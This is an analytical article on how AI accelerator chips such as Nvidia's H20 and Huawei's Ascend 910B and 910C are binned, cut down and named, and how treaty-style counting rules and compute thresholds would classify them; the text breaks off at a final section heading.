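Every silicon wafer has some defects, and a single defect can ruin a die. But an AI die consists largely of repeated blocks called cores, which split the arithmetic between them. If one core is faulty, the maker can switch it off and sell the die with the remaining cores. Makers sort dies of one design into product grades by how many parts work and how fast they run, a practice called binning.

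Huawei's first Ascend 910, released in 2019, makes a convenient example because its dimensions are public. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University that tracks Chinese AI chips, puts the computing die at 456 square millimeters and calculates that 120 of them fit on a standard wafer. The die has 32 cores of 5.7 square millimeters each, which take up about 40 percent of its area. For the rest of the calculation, assume that:

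- defects fall at random, with an average of 0.2 per square centimeter
- a defect inside a core disables only that core
- a defect anywhere else ruins the die
- a finished wafer costs $9,600

The chance that an area of A square centimeters has no defects is then e^(−0.2 × A). The area outside the cores, 2.74 square centimeters, has no defects on 58 percent of dies, or about 69 of the 120. Each core has a 98.9 percent chance of working, so about 69 percent of those dies have all 32 cores working.

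| Condition of the die | Dies per wafer |
|---|---|
| Ruined by a defect outside the cores | 51 |
| All 32 cores work | 48 |
| 31 cores work | 18 |
| 30 cores work | 3 |
| Fewer than 30 cores work | Less than 1 |

If the maker sells only perfect dies, it gets 48 from each wafer, at a cost of $200 each. If it also sells a 30-core grade, it gets 69, at an average cost of $139. The proportional gain is larger when the defect rate is higher. With 0.5 defects per square centimeter, only 12 dies would be perfect, and adding the lower grade would raise the number for sale to about 29. Huawei did something like this with the first 910, which CSET found in models with 30 to 32 active cores.

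A lower grade can contain good dies. In the first example, 21 dies per wafer have one or two faulty cores. If customers order 30 of the cheaper chips per wafer, the maker has to switch off two working cores in each of nine perfect dies. Buyers then get chips with the same name and rated speed, although some of the dies could do more.

Makers also sort chips by clock speed. Dies from the same wafer differ slightly in how fast they can run without errors or overheating, so a maker can sell the slower ones at a lower rated speed. As with cores, the rating is a minimum that every chip in the grade must reach, and many could run faster.

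### Switching off circuits that work

Chipmakers usually disable a core with fuses, tiny elements on the die that an electric current can permanently change. When the chip starts up, its control circuits read the fuses and leave the marked cores switched off. Nobody can practically restore a blown fuse, so blowing one is the closest equivalent in chip production to destroying a bomber's nuclear pylons.

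If the fuse only sets a default that software can override, though, the owner can still turn the core back on. In 2009, owners of some two- and three-core AMD Phenom II processors discovered that a motherboard setting turned on the cores AMD had disabled. Some of these cores worked perfectly, presumably because AMD had disabled good ones to fill orders for cheaper processors.

A maker can also limit a chip in firmware, the low-level software that controls the hardware. Firmware can cap the clock speed or power, or slow down particular operations. A company can change it at almost no cost, even after the sale, to impose a limit or loosen one. In February 2021 Nvidia began selling the RTX 3060, a graphics card with a software limiter meant to make it less attractive to cryptocurrency miners. The following month Nvidia accidentally released a driver that removed the limiter on some systems.

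A maker can limit a chip's speed with a fuse or with firmware, and the data sheet would list the same speed either way. A fused chip would probably stay at that speed for life, but an update could quickly lift a firmware limit.

### Changing what surrounds the die

Memory is easy to vary because it sits beside the computing die in separate stacks. Nvidia's H100 and H200 have the same computing die and the same arithmetic speed, but the H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory and the H100 has 80. A company can also reduce the speed of the interconnect, the links through which chips exchange data. This hardly matters for work that fits on one chip, but it can slow a large model spread over many chips.

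Putting two dies in a package increases speed without requiring a larger die. Under the assumptions above, only 16 percent of dies twice the size of the Ascend 910's would be perfect, and a wafer would yield at most ten perfect ones. The same wafer yields 48 perfect dies of the normal size. Because the maker can test dies before joining them, it can pair these to make 24 two-die packages.

Counting the pieces in a package doesn't show how many of them compute. According to *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* (Tom's Hardware), the original Ascend 910 has eight pieces: one computing die (the AI processor), one input-output die, four memory stacks and two blank dies included only to make the package uniform.

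The cheapest change is rebadging, or selling the same hardware under a new name. In 2008 Nvidia sold its GeForce 8800 GT graphics card again, nearly unchanged, as the 9800 GT. Huawei's names cause the opposite problem, because similar or identical names refer to different hardware. CSET notes that the 2019 chip came in models called the Ascend 910 A and the Ascend 910 B, while the Ascend 910B, without the second space, is a different chip that came out three years later. CSET also believes Huawei reduced the 910B1 from 25 active cores to 24 without renaming it. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a paper on Huawei's newer servers, calls the two-die 910C the "Ascend 910".

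### The chips side by side

Chip companies don't publish everything outside analysts need to compare their products. Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Hardware*, a database of more than 180 accelerators, relies on manufacturers' data sheets and often leaves columns empty because data is unavailable. The table below combines published and widely reported specifications, with "≈" marking estimates. Speed is in trillions of operations per second on 16-bit numbers unless otherwise noted, and TPP, the US measure, is speed multiplied by bit length.

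| Chip | Speed | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Links to other chips (GB/s) | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | 80 | 2.0 | 600 | 4,992 |
| Nvidia A800 | 312 | 80 | 2.0 | 400 | 4,992 |
| Nvidia H100 | 989.5 | 80 | 3.35 | 900 | 15,832 |
| Nvidia H800 | 989.5 | 80 | 3.35 | 400 | 15,832 |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 96 | 4.0 | 900 | 2,368 |
| Nvidia H200 | 989.5 | 141 | 4.8 | 900 | 15,832 |
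| Ascend 910, fastest model | 320 | 32 | 1.2 | – | 5,120 |
| Ascend 910B1 | 400 | 64 | 1.6 | – | 6,400 |
| Ascend 910B4 | 280 | 32 | 0.8 | – | 4,480 |
| Ascend 910C | ≈750–780 | ≈128 | ≈3.2 | ≈800 | ≈12,000–12,500 |
| Ascend 950DT (as planned in 2025) | 1,000 at 8 bits | 144 | 4.0 | 2,000 | 8,000 |

The H20 has less than a sixth of the H100's TPP but more memory and higher memory bandwidth, a combination that would not arise by accident in manufacturing.

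### How Nvidia designed for the thresholds

In October 2022 BIS restricted exports to China of chips that had both the equivalent of a TPP of at least 4,800 and links to other chips totaling at least 600 gigabytes per second. The A100 was just above the first threshold and exactly at the second. Nvidia needed to get below only one of them, so it slowed the links to 400 gigabytes per second, left the arithmetic speed that counts toward TPP unchanged, and sold the result in China as the A800. It modified the much faster H100 in the same way to make the H800.

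Good software could partly make up for the slower links. Zuo and colleagues describe how the Chinese company DeepSeek ran its V3 and R1 models on H800s, using 144 of them together to generate answers. DeepSeek split the work into two batches so the chips could compute on one while they exchanged data for the other.

BIS closed this route a year later. Its 2023 rule dropped the link threshold, so the A800 and H800 needed licenses because of their TPP alone. It also introduced performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the die in square millimeters. This was meant to stop a company from splitting a powerful chip into several small ones that each stayed under the limit. Apart from the main threshold of 4,800, a data-center chip came under control in either of these ranges:

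| Condition | Minimum TPP | Minimum density |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2,400 | 1.6 |
| Second | 1,600 | 3.2 |

The H20 falls just outside both. Its TPP of 2,368 is 1.3 percent below 2,400, and its 814-square-millimeter die gives it a density of about 2.9. Nvidia could not have used a small, cheap die at that TPP, because any die smaller than 740 square millimeters would have exceeded the density limit. The rule therefore gave Nvidia a reason to use the large Hopper die from the H100 and leave most of the die's arithmetic capacity idle.

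Nvidia seems to have reduced the H20's speed in two ways. The full Hopper design has 144 processor blocks, each roughly comparable to a core. The H100 uses 132 of them, so even Nvidia's full-speed product leaves room for faulty blocks. Software running on an H20 detects only 78. At the H100's speed per block, those 78 would perform about 585 trillion operations per second. The H20 is rated at 148 trillion, about a quarter of that, so Nvidia must also have slowed the matrix arithmetic within each block. The published specifications, including the rated speed, do not show whether Nvidia used fuses, firmware or both, which affects how much speed an owner could recover.

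Neither the 2022 nor the 2023 thresholds limited memory bandwidth, so Nvidia could keep it high, which made the H20 much more useful than its TPP suggests. *SGEMM-cube* (2025), a paper on programming the first Ascend 910, divides the chip's arithmetic speed by its memory bandwidth to find how many operations it must perform on each byte it reads to reach its full arithmetic speed. The result for that Ascend was about 213. The same calculation gives about 295 for the H100 and only 37 for the H20.

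A chip running a language model has to read the model's weights from memory for each new token, or word fragment. With 16-bit weights, the chip does roughly one operation per byte read for each user it is serving. With fewer than about 37 users, memory speed limits both chips, and the H20 should be about a fifth faster than the H100. This estimate leaves out the memory that holds each user's conversation, but it explains why a chip with 15 percent of the H100's arithmetic speed could still be attractive for running models. Training depends far more on arithmetic, so a buyer would need nearly seven H20s to match one H100.

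The US government eventually restricted the H20 too. In April 2025 Nvidia disclosed that it would need a license to sell the chip to China, and that the requirement also covered other chips with the H20's memory bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth. The Next Platform's *The Separate But Equal AI Realms Of China And The US* suggested that the new controls gave Huawei a perfect time to start talking about its next accelerators.

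Nvidia had designed three successive chips to fit the rules in force, each time reducing only the specifications that the thresholds measured. This was not improper, since the rules were public and Nvidia sold the chips openly. But each design complied only until BIS changed what the thresholds measured.

### The Ascend 910B, a new die with an old name

Huawei changed its chip because it had to change manufacturers. TSMC of Taiwan, the world's largest contract chipmaker, produced the first Ascend 910, but US restrictions in 2020 stopped it from making Huawei's chips. Huawei turned to SMIC, in mainland China, and needed at least two years to redesign the chip and have it made there, according to CSET. The redesigned chip, the 910B, first appeared in technical documents in October 2022.

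| Feature | Ascend 910 (2019) | Ascend 910B (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | TSMC | SMIC, officially |
| Active cores | 30–32 | 20–25 |
| Vector units per core | 1 | 2 |
| Largest on-chip cache | 32 MB | 192 MB |
| Maximum memory | 32 GB | 64 GB |

CSET considered two explanations for the lower number of cores. The die may still have had 32 cores, with manufacturing defects at SMIC leaving only 20 to 25 usable, or Huawei may have designed a die with fewer cores to fit more dies on each wafer. Removing six cores from the old die, for example, would have reduced its area to 422 square millimeters and allowed 131 dies per wafer instead of 120.

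The yield calculation makes the first explanation unlikely. An average of 25 working cores out of 32 would require about 4.3 defects per square centimeter. At that density, the area outside the cores would almost never work. Even if spare circuits protected three quarters of that area, only about 5 percent of dies would work at all. The model is rough because real defects tend to cluster, but photographs of the silicon also support the second explanation. Tom's Hardware reported that the 910B's computing die has fewer cores than the 910's and differs significantly in other ways. The 910B is therefore not a lower grade of the old chip, despite its name.

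The 910B was also a smaller improvement over the 910 than Huawei's numbers suggest. The fastest 910 has a rated speed of 320 trillion operations per second, and the fastest 910B has one of 400 trillion. CSET attributes 40 trillion of the difference to a higher clock speed and 20 trillion to additional vector units, which handle simpler operations than the main matrix units. The remaining 20 trillion arose because Huawei counted only the matrix units on the 910 but counted both kinds on the 910B. If both kinds were counted on the 910, it would be rated at 340 trillion, and its TPP would rise from 5,120 to 5,440.

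The 910B comes in at least four speed grades, which combine several kinds of branching. CSET calculates their speed by multiplying 8,704 operations per core per clock cycle by the number of cores and the clock speed. The specifications of three of the grades illustrate the differences:

| Grade | Active cores | Clock speed | Rated speed (trillions per second) | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 910B1 | 25, later 24 | – | 400 | 64 GB |
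| 910B3 | 20 | 1.8 GHz | 313 | 64 GB |
| 910B4 | 20 | 1.65 GHz | 280 | 32 GB |

The 910B3 and 910B4 have the same number of active cores, but the 910B4 runs more slowly and has two memory stacks instead of four. Some Huawei documents list clock speeds of 1.5 GHz for the 910B4 and 1.65 GHz for the 910B3. CSET rejected both figures because they did not match the rated speeds. An outsider who relied on a single data sheet could easily have recorded the wrong figure.

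### The Ascend 910C, two dies in a package

Huawei's next chip had twice as much silicon. Zuo and colleagues, most of whom work at Huawei, describe a package with eight memory stacks and two identical computing dies, each with 24 matrix cores and 48 vector units. Their paper does not use the name 910C. But Xu (2025), a Huawei executive, explains in the speech *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* that CloudMatrix384, the system in the paper, is a cloud service running on machines with up to 384 Ascend 910C chips.

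CSET had earlier concluded that Huawei scaled the 910C back to match the 910B, because the documentation first listed 50 cores and later 24. The chip's two-die design suggests that the documentation instead switched from counting the cores in the whole package to counting those in one die. Fifty cores would be two dies of 25, the original count for the 910B1, and 24 is probably the count for one die.

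Its speed per package can be estimated in three ways:

1. Xu said that 384 chips deliver up to 300,000 trillion operations per second, or about 781 trillion each. If these are 16-bit operations, the TPP is 12,500.
2. CSET's formula gives 376 trillion for 24 cores at 1.8 GHz, so two dies would deliver 752 trillion, for a TPP of about 12,000.
3. Zuo and colleagues measured 6,688 tokens per second per chip while it read prompts, and an efficiency of 4.45 tokens per second for each trillion operations per second. Dividing the first by the second gives about 1,500 trillion. That is twice the previous estimate, as one would expect for 8-bit numbers, and again gives a TPP of about 12,000.

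The close agreement makes a TPP estimate of 12,000 to 12,500 fairly reliable. The memory figures in the main table are less certain because they depend on the assumption that each of the eight stacks has the same capacity and bandwidth as those in the 910B. That would give a total of 128 gigabytes and 3.2 terabytes per second.

It is harder to establish who made the dies. In 2025, The Next Platform gave the official version, that SMIC made both the 910B and the 910C. But later that year the research firm TechInsights took apart several 910Cs and concluded that TSMC had made their computing dies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). The memory came from Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea. TSMC did not dispute that the die was its own, but Notebookcheck reported its reply that this was the same die TechInsights had analyzed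 in October 2024 and that production and sales had since stopped.

TechInsights had reportedly found that earlier die in a 910B. If so, at least some 910Cs are pairs of 910B dies, which fits the core counts and speeds, and dies from two manufacturers may be on the market under one model name. The teardowns covered too few samples to show what proportion of the dies came from TSMC.

The totals depend heavily on whether one counts packages or dies. Notebookcheck cited an expected output of 653,000 Ascend 910C packages made with TSMC dies. Those packages would contain about 1.3 million dies.

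### New labels on restricted chips

Huawei chose its own confusing names, but in a U.S. case, prosecutors allege that smugglers invented a brand to hide what they were exporting. *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, a December 2025 press release from the U.S. Department of Justice, describes three related prosecutions.

Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. They falsified shipping papers to hide what the goods were and where they were going.

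The relabeling appears in a separate complaint against Fanyue Gong, the owner of a New York technology company. According to the complaint, conspirators bought Nvidia chips through intermediaries who claimed the customers were in the United States or in countries that needed no license. At several American warehouses, people working for Gong allegedly replaced the Nvidia labels with the name "SANDKYAN", a company that did not exist. The export papers described the chips as generic computer parts. A third defendant, Benlin Yuan, allegedly helped recruit people to inspect the mislabeled chips for a Hong Kong logistics company. The charges against Gong and Yuan were unproven when the department published them, and Hsu's guilty plea does not establish that Gong relabeled anything.

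If the allegations are true, the scheme changed only the label and the paperwork. The die, memory and speed stayed the same, so anyone who tested a chip could have identified it. The buyers presumably wanted that hardware, and the new label only had to deceive people who never turned the chips on.

Trade statistics have the same weakness, since customs categories cover many kinds of server. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that China records 75 times more imports of servers from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan records as exports to China. Much of the gap arises because China records where a product was made, while Taiwan records its first destination. A Taiwanese server shipped through Malaysia therefore appears in China's figures as an import from Taiwan, but in Taiwan's as an export to Malaysia. But servers arriving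 through Malaysia and Indonesia were worth $350,000 to $450,000 on average, which the analysts consider typical of AI servers. These prices are good evidence of a large trade in accelerators, but they don't show which models were shipped or which shipments were illegal.

### Both product lines in late 2026

Since January 2026, BIS has considered licenses to sell China the H200, which is more powerful than the H20, case by case. According to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), the US government approved sales to ten Chinese companies and collected a 25 percent tariff as the chips passed through the United States. Nvidia could therefore apply to sell China the full Hopper die, with its full arithmetic performance and faster memory than the H100's.

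A license did not guarantee a sale. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) describes congressional records of licenses that BIS granted to Nvidia and its competitor AMD between December 2025 and May 2026. The entries are marked "Approved, not shipped". The Express Tribune reported that Beijing restricted imports to encourage the use of Chinese chips, and that by November about 600,000 H200s were stored in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval. That stockpile has about the same total TPP as four million H20s.

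On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China, where it had sold $2.4 billion worth in the quarter ending October 25. Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. New US rules that month also barred advanced American chips from foreign data centers that serve Chinese customers remotely, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Jensen Huang, whom Kress had replaced, soon returned to the company, but The Star's *Jensen Huang’s return steadies Nvidia* (2026) reported that export controls and congressional investigations were still weighing on its business in China and Southeast Asia.

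Liu reported in *Nvidia Plots China Comeback With New AI Chip* that Nvidia planned to begin small shipments of another chip tailored to Chinese customers by the end of the year, and that several customers had already ordered it.

Huawei has begun to offer chips that differ mainly in memory. In his 2025 speech, Xu introduced the Ascend 950PR and 950DT, which share one die design. The PR has cheaper memory and is meant for reading prompts, which depends mostly on arithmetic. The DT has faster memory for training models and generating answers. Huawei planned the same arithmetic speed for both, so TPP does not distinguish them.

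That TPP is 8,000, about a third lower than the estimate for the older 910C, whose TPP is the total for two dies. The 950 series has other advantages, including links that are two and a half times as fast. It also supports 4-bit numbers, which doubles its operations per second but leaves its TPP unchanged.

By September 2026 Huawei had put large Ascend 950 systems into commercial use and deployed more than 1,000 of the 910C machines, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). At 384 packages per machine and two computing dies per package, 1,000 of the 910C machines would hold 384,000 packages and 768,000 dies. On November 30 Huawei began offering Ascend 950 computing to customers outside China through its cloud service, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026).

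Huawei plans to split the next generation the same way, releasing the Ascend 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third. Both dates are earlier than the one Xu gave in 2025. A system of 4,096 of these chips should deliver up to 8 quintillion 8-bit operations per second, which implies a TPP of about 15,600 per chip, almost the same as the H200's.

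## Classifying the H20, Ascend 910B and Ascend 910C under treaty rules

Nvidia made the H20 by slowing down a much faster chip. Huawei redesigned the die for the Ascend 910B but kept almost the same name as its predecessor, then put two such dies in one package to make the 910C. If a treaty rated each chip type, the type assigned to each of these products would determine how much of its owner's allowance it used.

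The missile tests need some translation first. TPP is the closest counterpart to throw-weight, since both describe what the item can deliver. The computing dies in a package correspond loosely to a missile's stages, and the area of a die to a missile's dimensions. These pairings are inferences, and negotiators could choose others. With them, one can write three rules from the treaty texts, and published draft agreements supply a fourth:

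| Rule | What makes a chip a new type |
|---|---|
| Five percent rule (SALT II) | A different number of computing dies, or a difference of more than 5 percent in TPP, die area, memory capacity, memory bandwidth or link speed |
| Reduced-load rule (SALT II with its exemption) | The same, except that a cut-down chip keeps its parent's type |
| START rule | A different number of computing dies, a 10 percent change in die area, or a 21 percent rise in TPP together with a 5 percent change in die area; lesser changes, and any change in memory or links, make a variant |
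| Formula | Nothing; each chip counts by its performance |

Four of the figures in the five percent rule come from the list BIS uses to decide whether two products are the same. The START rule excludes memory from the test for a new type, just as START excluded the front section when measuring a missile's length.

For the first three rules, we assume that the parties rate each type at the TPP of its fastest product when the type enters the treaty, and that later variants keep that rating. An H100's rating is 15,832, and the other ratings are easiest to compare as fractions of that number.

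### The five percent rule

The fastest versions of all three chips are clearly new types when compared with their closest predecessors:

| Feature | H20 against H100 | 910B1 against original 910 | 910C against 910B1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing dies | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 2 and 1 |
| TPP | −85% | +25% | +88% to +95% |
| Memory capacity | +20% | +100% | +100% |
| Memory bandwidth | +19% | +30% | +100% |
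| Link speed | None | Unknown | About +100% |

A five percent test is hard to apply to the Ascend chips because it needs figures accurate to better than five percent. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026), a paper on metering computing power, reports that Huawei has never published chip-level specifications for the 910B. It uses a third-party estimate of about 400 trillion operations per second, plus or minus 6 percent, so the top of the range is almost 13 percent above the bottom. Estimates for the 910C are closer together but still differ by more than 5 percent. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined* puts it at up to 800 trillion, while the lowest estimate based on core counts and measured speeds is about 750 trillion.

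The 910B1 is still new at the bottom of its range. At 376 trillion operations per second its TPP is 6,016, which is 11 percent above even the most generous figure for the original 910. But the slower 910B3, with a TPP of 313 × 16 = 5,008, gives a different answer for each way of rating the old chip:

| Figure for the original 910 | TPP | 910B3 compared with it |
|---|---|---|
| 256 trillion operations per second | 4,096 | +22% |
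| 320 trillion, fastest model | 5,120 | −2% |
| 340 trillion, fastest model with vector units counted | 5,440 | −8% |

TechInsights calculated the lowest figure, for a clock speed of 1 GHz, and the other two come from CSET. Counting the vector units changes the old chip's rating by 6 percent, which is more than the treaty margin. If TPP were the only listed feature, Huawei could choose the middle figure and declare the 910B3 an old chip. Under the full list, the 910B3 is new because it has twice the memory of the 910.

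### Cut-down chips and SALT II's exemption

SALT II let a state deploy an old missile with fewer reentry vehicles than it once carried, even if its throw-weight fell by far more than five percent. The H20's drop in TPP looks like the same kind of change, because the H20 still contains the H100's compute die.

If the exemption were copied word for word, though, it would not cover the H20, because it applies only to decreases and the H20 has more memory than the H100. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, describes the H100 as one Hopper die with five memory stacks. Each stack therefore provides 16 gigabytes of memory and 0.67 terabytes per second of bandwidth. Six would provide 96 gigabytes and 4.02 terabytes per second, which is almost exactly the H20's specification. Nvidia seems to have disabled most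 of the chip's arithmetic capacity and added a memory stack.

The H200 looks like a better parent, since the H20 has less memory, lower memory bandwidth and a lower TPP. But both chips have six memory stacks, and the H200's are newer and larger. The SALT II text published by the Federation of American Scientists requires the whole decrease to come from fewer reentry vehicles or penetration aids and less propellant. A separate provision barred existing missiles with several reentry vehicles from carrying lighter ones than they had already flown. By analogy, replacing large memory stacks with small ones is different from leaving some out, and a strict reader would call the H20 new in relation to the H200 too.

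For the H20 to keep its parent's type, a drafter would have to tie the exemption to the die. A product built on a listed die would then keep that die's type, regardless of how much of the arithmetic its maker disabled or what memory surrounded the die. The reduced-load results below use this version of the exemption.

The difference is large. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's latest regulation-compliant H20 GPU for China has been delayed* lists the H20 at 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 296 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Both give a TPP of 2,368, and 2,368 ÷ 15,832 is 0.15. There are also bases for a rating other than the H20's own speed and its parent's:

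| Basis for the rating | H100s per H20 | What 10,000 H20s count as |
|---|---|---|
| Speed as sold | 0.15 | 1,496 |
| Active processor blocks at H100 speed (78 of 132) | 0.59 | 5,909 |
| Parent type | 1.00 | 10,000 |
| Every block on the die (144 of 132) | 1.09 | 10,909 |

A state with an allowance of 100,000 H100s could hold about 669,000 H20s under the first rating but only 100,000 under the parent chip's rating. The figure of 78 blocks is less certain than the others because, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*, Nvidia never disclosed it and it comes from an entry in a public benchmark database. Which basis is fair depends on how much of the missing speed an owner could recover.

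Under the five percent rule, some cut-down chips, such as the A800 and H800, are new types because their links are slower, but the exemption returns them to the types of the A100 and H100. They use up the same amount of the allowance either way, because each has the same TPP as the chip it was cut down from.

The Ascend 910B4 fits the original SALT II exemption better than the H20 does. It has two memory stacks instead of the 910B1's four, each the same size, as well as fewer active cores and a lower clock speed. The lower clock speed is comparable to a smaller load of propellant, which SALT II exempted only if the missile also carried fewer reentry vehicles or penetration aids. Under the exemption, a 910B4 is classified as the same type as the 910B1 and counts as 0.40 of an H100, instead of the 0.28 it would count as based on its own speed.

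### Wider margins and variants

Under the START rule, the H20 is a variant of the H100. Its die is the same size, and its slower speed doesn't make it new. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Terms and Their Definitions* points out that only an increase in throw-weight could help make a missile new, so by analogy no amount of slowing would make a chip new. This American commentary also explains that the negotiators kept the word "variant" partly because it suggests a base model and its derivatives, which describes the Hopper family well. The H200 would be another variant, and all of them would count as 1.0.

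The 910B is much harder to classify. By Huawei's figures, its TPP is 25 percent higher than the original 910's, which passes START's 21 percent threshold, but the increase is only 17.6 percent if one counts the vector units on both chips. The classification also depends on the size of the new die. The original die measured 456 square millimeters, so a 5 percent change would mean a die smaller than about 433 or larger than about 479. CSET's example of a 910 die with six cores removed, at 422 square millimeters, would meet that test. But Huawei also enlarged the main cache sixfold, which takes up space, and it has not published the new die's area.

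Three outcomes are possible:

- If the area changed by 10 percent or more, the 910B is a new type and counts as 0.40.
- If it changed by 5 to 10 percent, the 910B is new by Huawei's accounting and a variant of the 910 by the consistent one. As a variant it counts as only 0.32.
- If it changed by less than 5 percent, the 910B is a variant whatever the accounting. A treaty that also copied START's cap on growth would then forbid a 25 percent rise in TPP but permit one of 17.6 percent.

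Russia's Topol-M missed START's throw-weight threshold by ten kilograms. The 910B could miss the equivalent threshold depending on which arithmetic units are counted. Wider margins reduce the number of borderline products, but the owner of a product near the threshold still has a reason to dispute the method of measurement.

### Counting in H100-equivalents

The fourth rule avoids the boundary because its calculation doesn't use types. Its most detailed version is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI. The draft defines one H100-equivalent as 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or a TPP of 15,824. States would have to place any cluster of more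 than 16 H100-equivalents in a monitored facility. A cluster's total is the sum of its chips' TPP.

The formula rates an H20 at 0.15, a 910B1 at 0.40, a 910B4 at 0.28 and a 910C at 0.76 to 0.79. The five percent rule gives the same ratings. When the margins are so narrow that almost every product becomes its own type, a list of types works like a formula but requires more paperwork.

Even the formula needs an agreed figure for each product. The draft uses 989 trillion operations per second for the H100, but Nvidia's specification is 989.5. Sixteen H100s therefore have a combined TPP of 253,312, which is above the draft's limit of 253,184. Read literally, the draft would require monitoring of the cluster it was meant to exempt. Article II of a companion draft, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, avoids the problem by rounding up to 990.

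The two drafts also differ on memory, and this difference matters far more. The companion draft counts only computing power, so a cluster would need 108 H20s to come under monitoring. Scher and colleagues also cover any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the total for 16 H100s with 80 gigabytes each, so 14 H20s would be enough.

| Chip | By TPP | By memory capacity | By memory bandwidth | Smallest cluster covered by either test |
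|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 17, ignoring the rounding |
| H200 | 1.00 | 1.76 | 1.43 | 10 |
| H20 | 0.15 | 1.20 | 1.19 | 14 |
| 910C | 0.76–0.79 | 1.60 | 0.96 | 11 |
| 910B1 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 21 |
| 910B4 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 41 |

The H20 is the weakest of the six chips by TPP but the second strongest by memory bandwidth, so its relative performance depends on the task. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023), analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis, reported that one of Nvidia's new chips for China would be over 20 percent faster than the H100 at running language models. IFP's *The H20 Problem* gives the same 20 percent figure for the H20, which is close to the chip's advantage in bandwidth. The H200 shows the same effect. It has the same TPP as the H100, but Nvidia advertises it as 1.9 times as fast at running one version of Meta's Llama 2 model.

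The H20 is much slower than the H100 at training. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s, working at half their peak 8-bit speed, would take about a week to perform 10²² operations, the level above which their draft requires a training run to be monitored. The same chips would take two years to reach 10²⁴, where the draft bans training. By the same calculation, the 13 H20s that a state could keep outside monitoring would take about 60 days to reach the first threshold and 16 years to reach the second. The memory test is very strict on the H20 if the aim is to limit training, but TPP alone is far too lenient for limiting how many AI systems a state can run.

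Scher and colleagues acknowledge that memory matters less overall than operations per second, and say they added the memory limit to stop people from spreading illicit training over many small clusters. A treaty could instead control memory separately. Since 2024, US export rules have covered memory stacks with a bandwidth of more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026).

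Number formats cause another problem. IFP's report on Hopper chips warns that speeds in different formats are not directly comparable. According to the report, Nvidia's newer B300 performs three times as many operations per second with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones. Since TPP multiplies speed by bit length, the B300's TPP is 1.5 times as high at 4 bits as at 8. The draft's two definitions of an H100-equivalent, one by 16-bit speed and one by TPP, give the same result for Hopper chips but would probably give different results for the B300.

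Later versions keep the basic approach. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) repeats the threshold of 16, and the conference version by Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) still relies on training thresholds and chip tracking. A technical body could update the definitions unless the United States or China vetoed the change. In an urgent case, its director could change the size of a covered cluster immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both countries approved it.

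The drafts still need chip types for record-keeping. Scher and colleagues would have each state register the type and quantity of chips in its covered clusters. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, also says that an agreement with a computing threshold must specify which chip types to track.

### Is the 910B the SS-25 of chips?

Of the three chips, the 910B has the closest treaty precedent, the Soviet SS-25 missile. Both are redesigned items with old designations. The Soviet names for the older SS-13 and the SS-25, RS-12 and RS-12M, were as similar as Huawei's names for its chips. In both cases, outsiders are unsure of the older item's exact performance, and the owner holds the records. The H20 resembles a converted bomber, with the old frame and less capability, and the 910C resembles Russia's RS-24, which is essentially a Topol-M with more warheads.

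The discrepancy is smaller for the 910B1 than it was for the SS-25. For the SS-25 to count as an SS-13, the American estimate for the older missile had to be 43 percent too low if the estimate for the newer one was right. For the 910B1 to count as an original 910, the older chip would need a TPP of 6,400 ÷ 1.05, or 6,095. That is 19 percent above the documented figure and 12 percent above the figure with vector units counted. The evidence is also easier to get, because anyone who obtains a 910B can open the package and measure the die.

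More importantly, Huawei has not made the Soviet claim. It sells the 910B under a commercial name and has never had to tell another government that the chip is a modernized 910. The comparison shows what a state could argue under a treaty, but it is not evidence of why Huawei chose the name.

Neither SALT II nor START classified weapons by name, and Huawei's naming shows why a chip treaty should not classify chips that way either. Two technical papers, Zuo and colleagues and *AMLA* (2025), call the dual-die Ascend 910C simply the "Ascend 910". If a treaty rated every chip called "Ascend 910" as the 2019 chip, a machine with 384 910Cs would count as 124 H100s, rather than the 291 to 303 it should count as based on its hardware performance.

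### One 910C or two 910Bs

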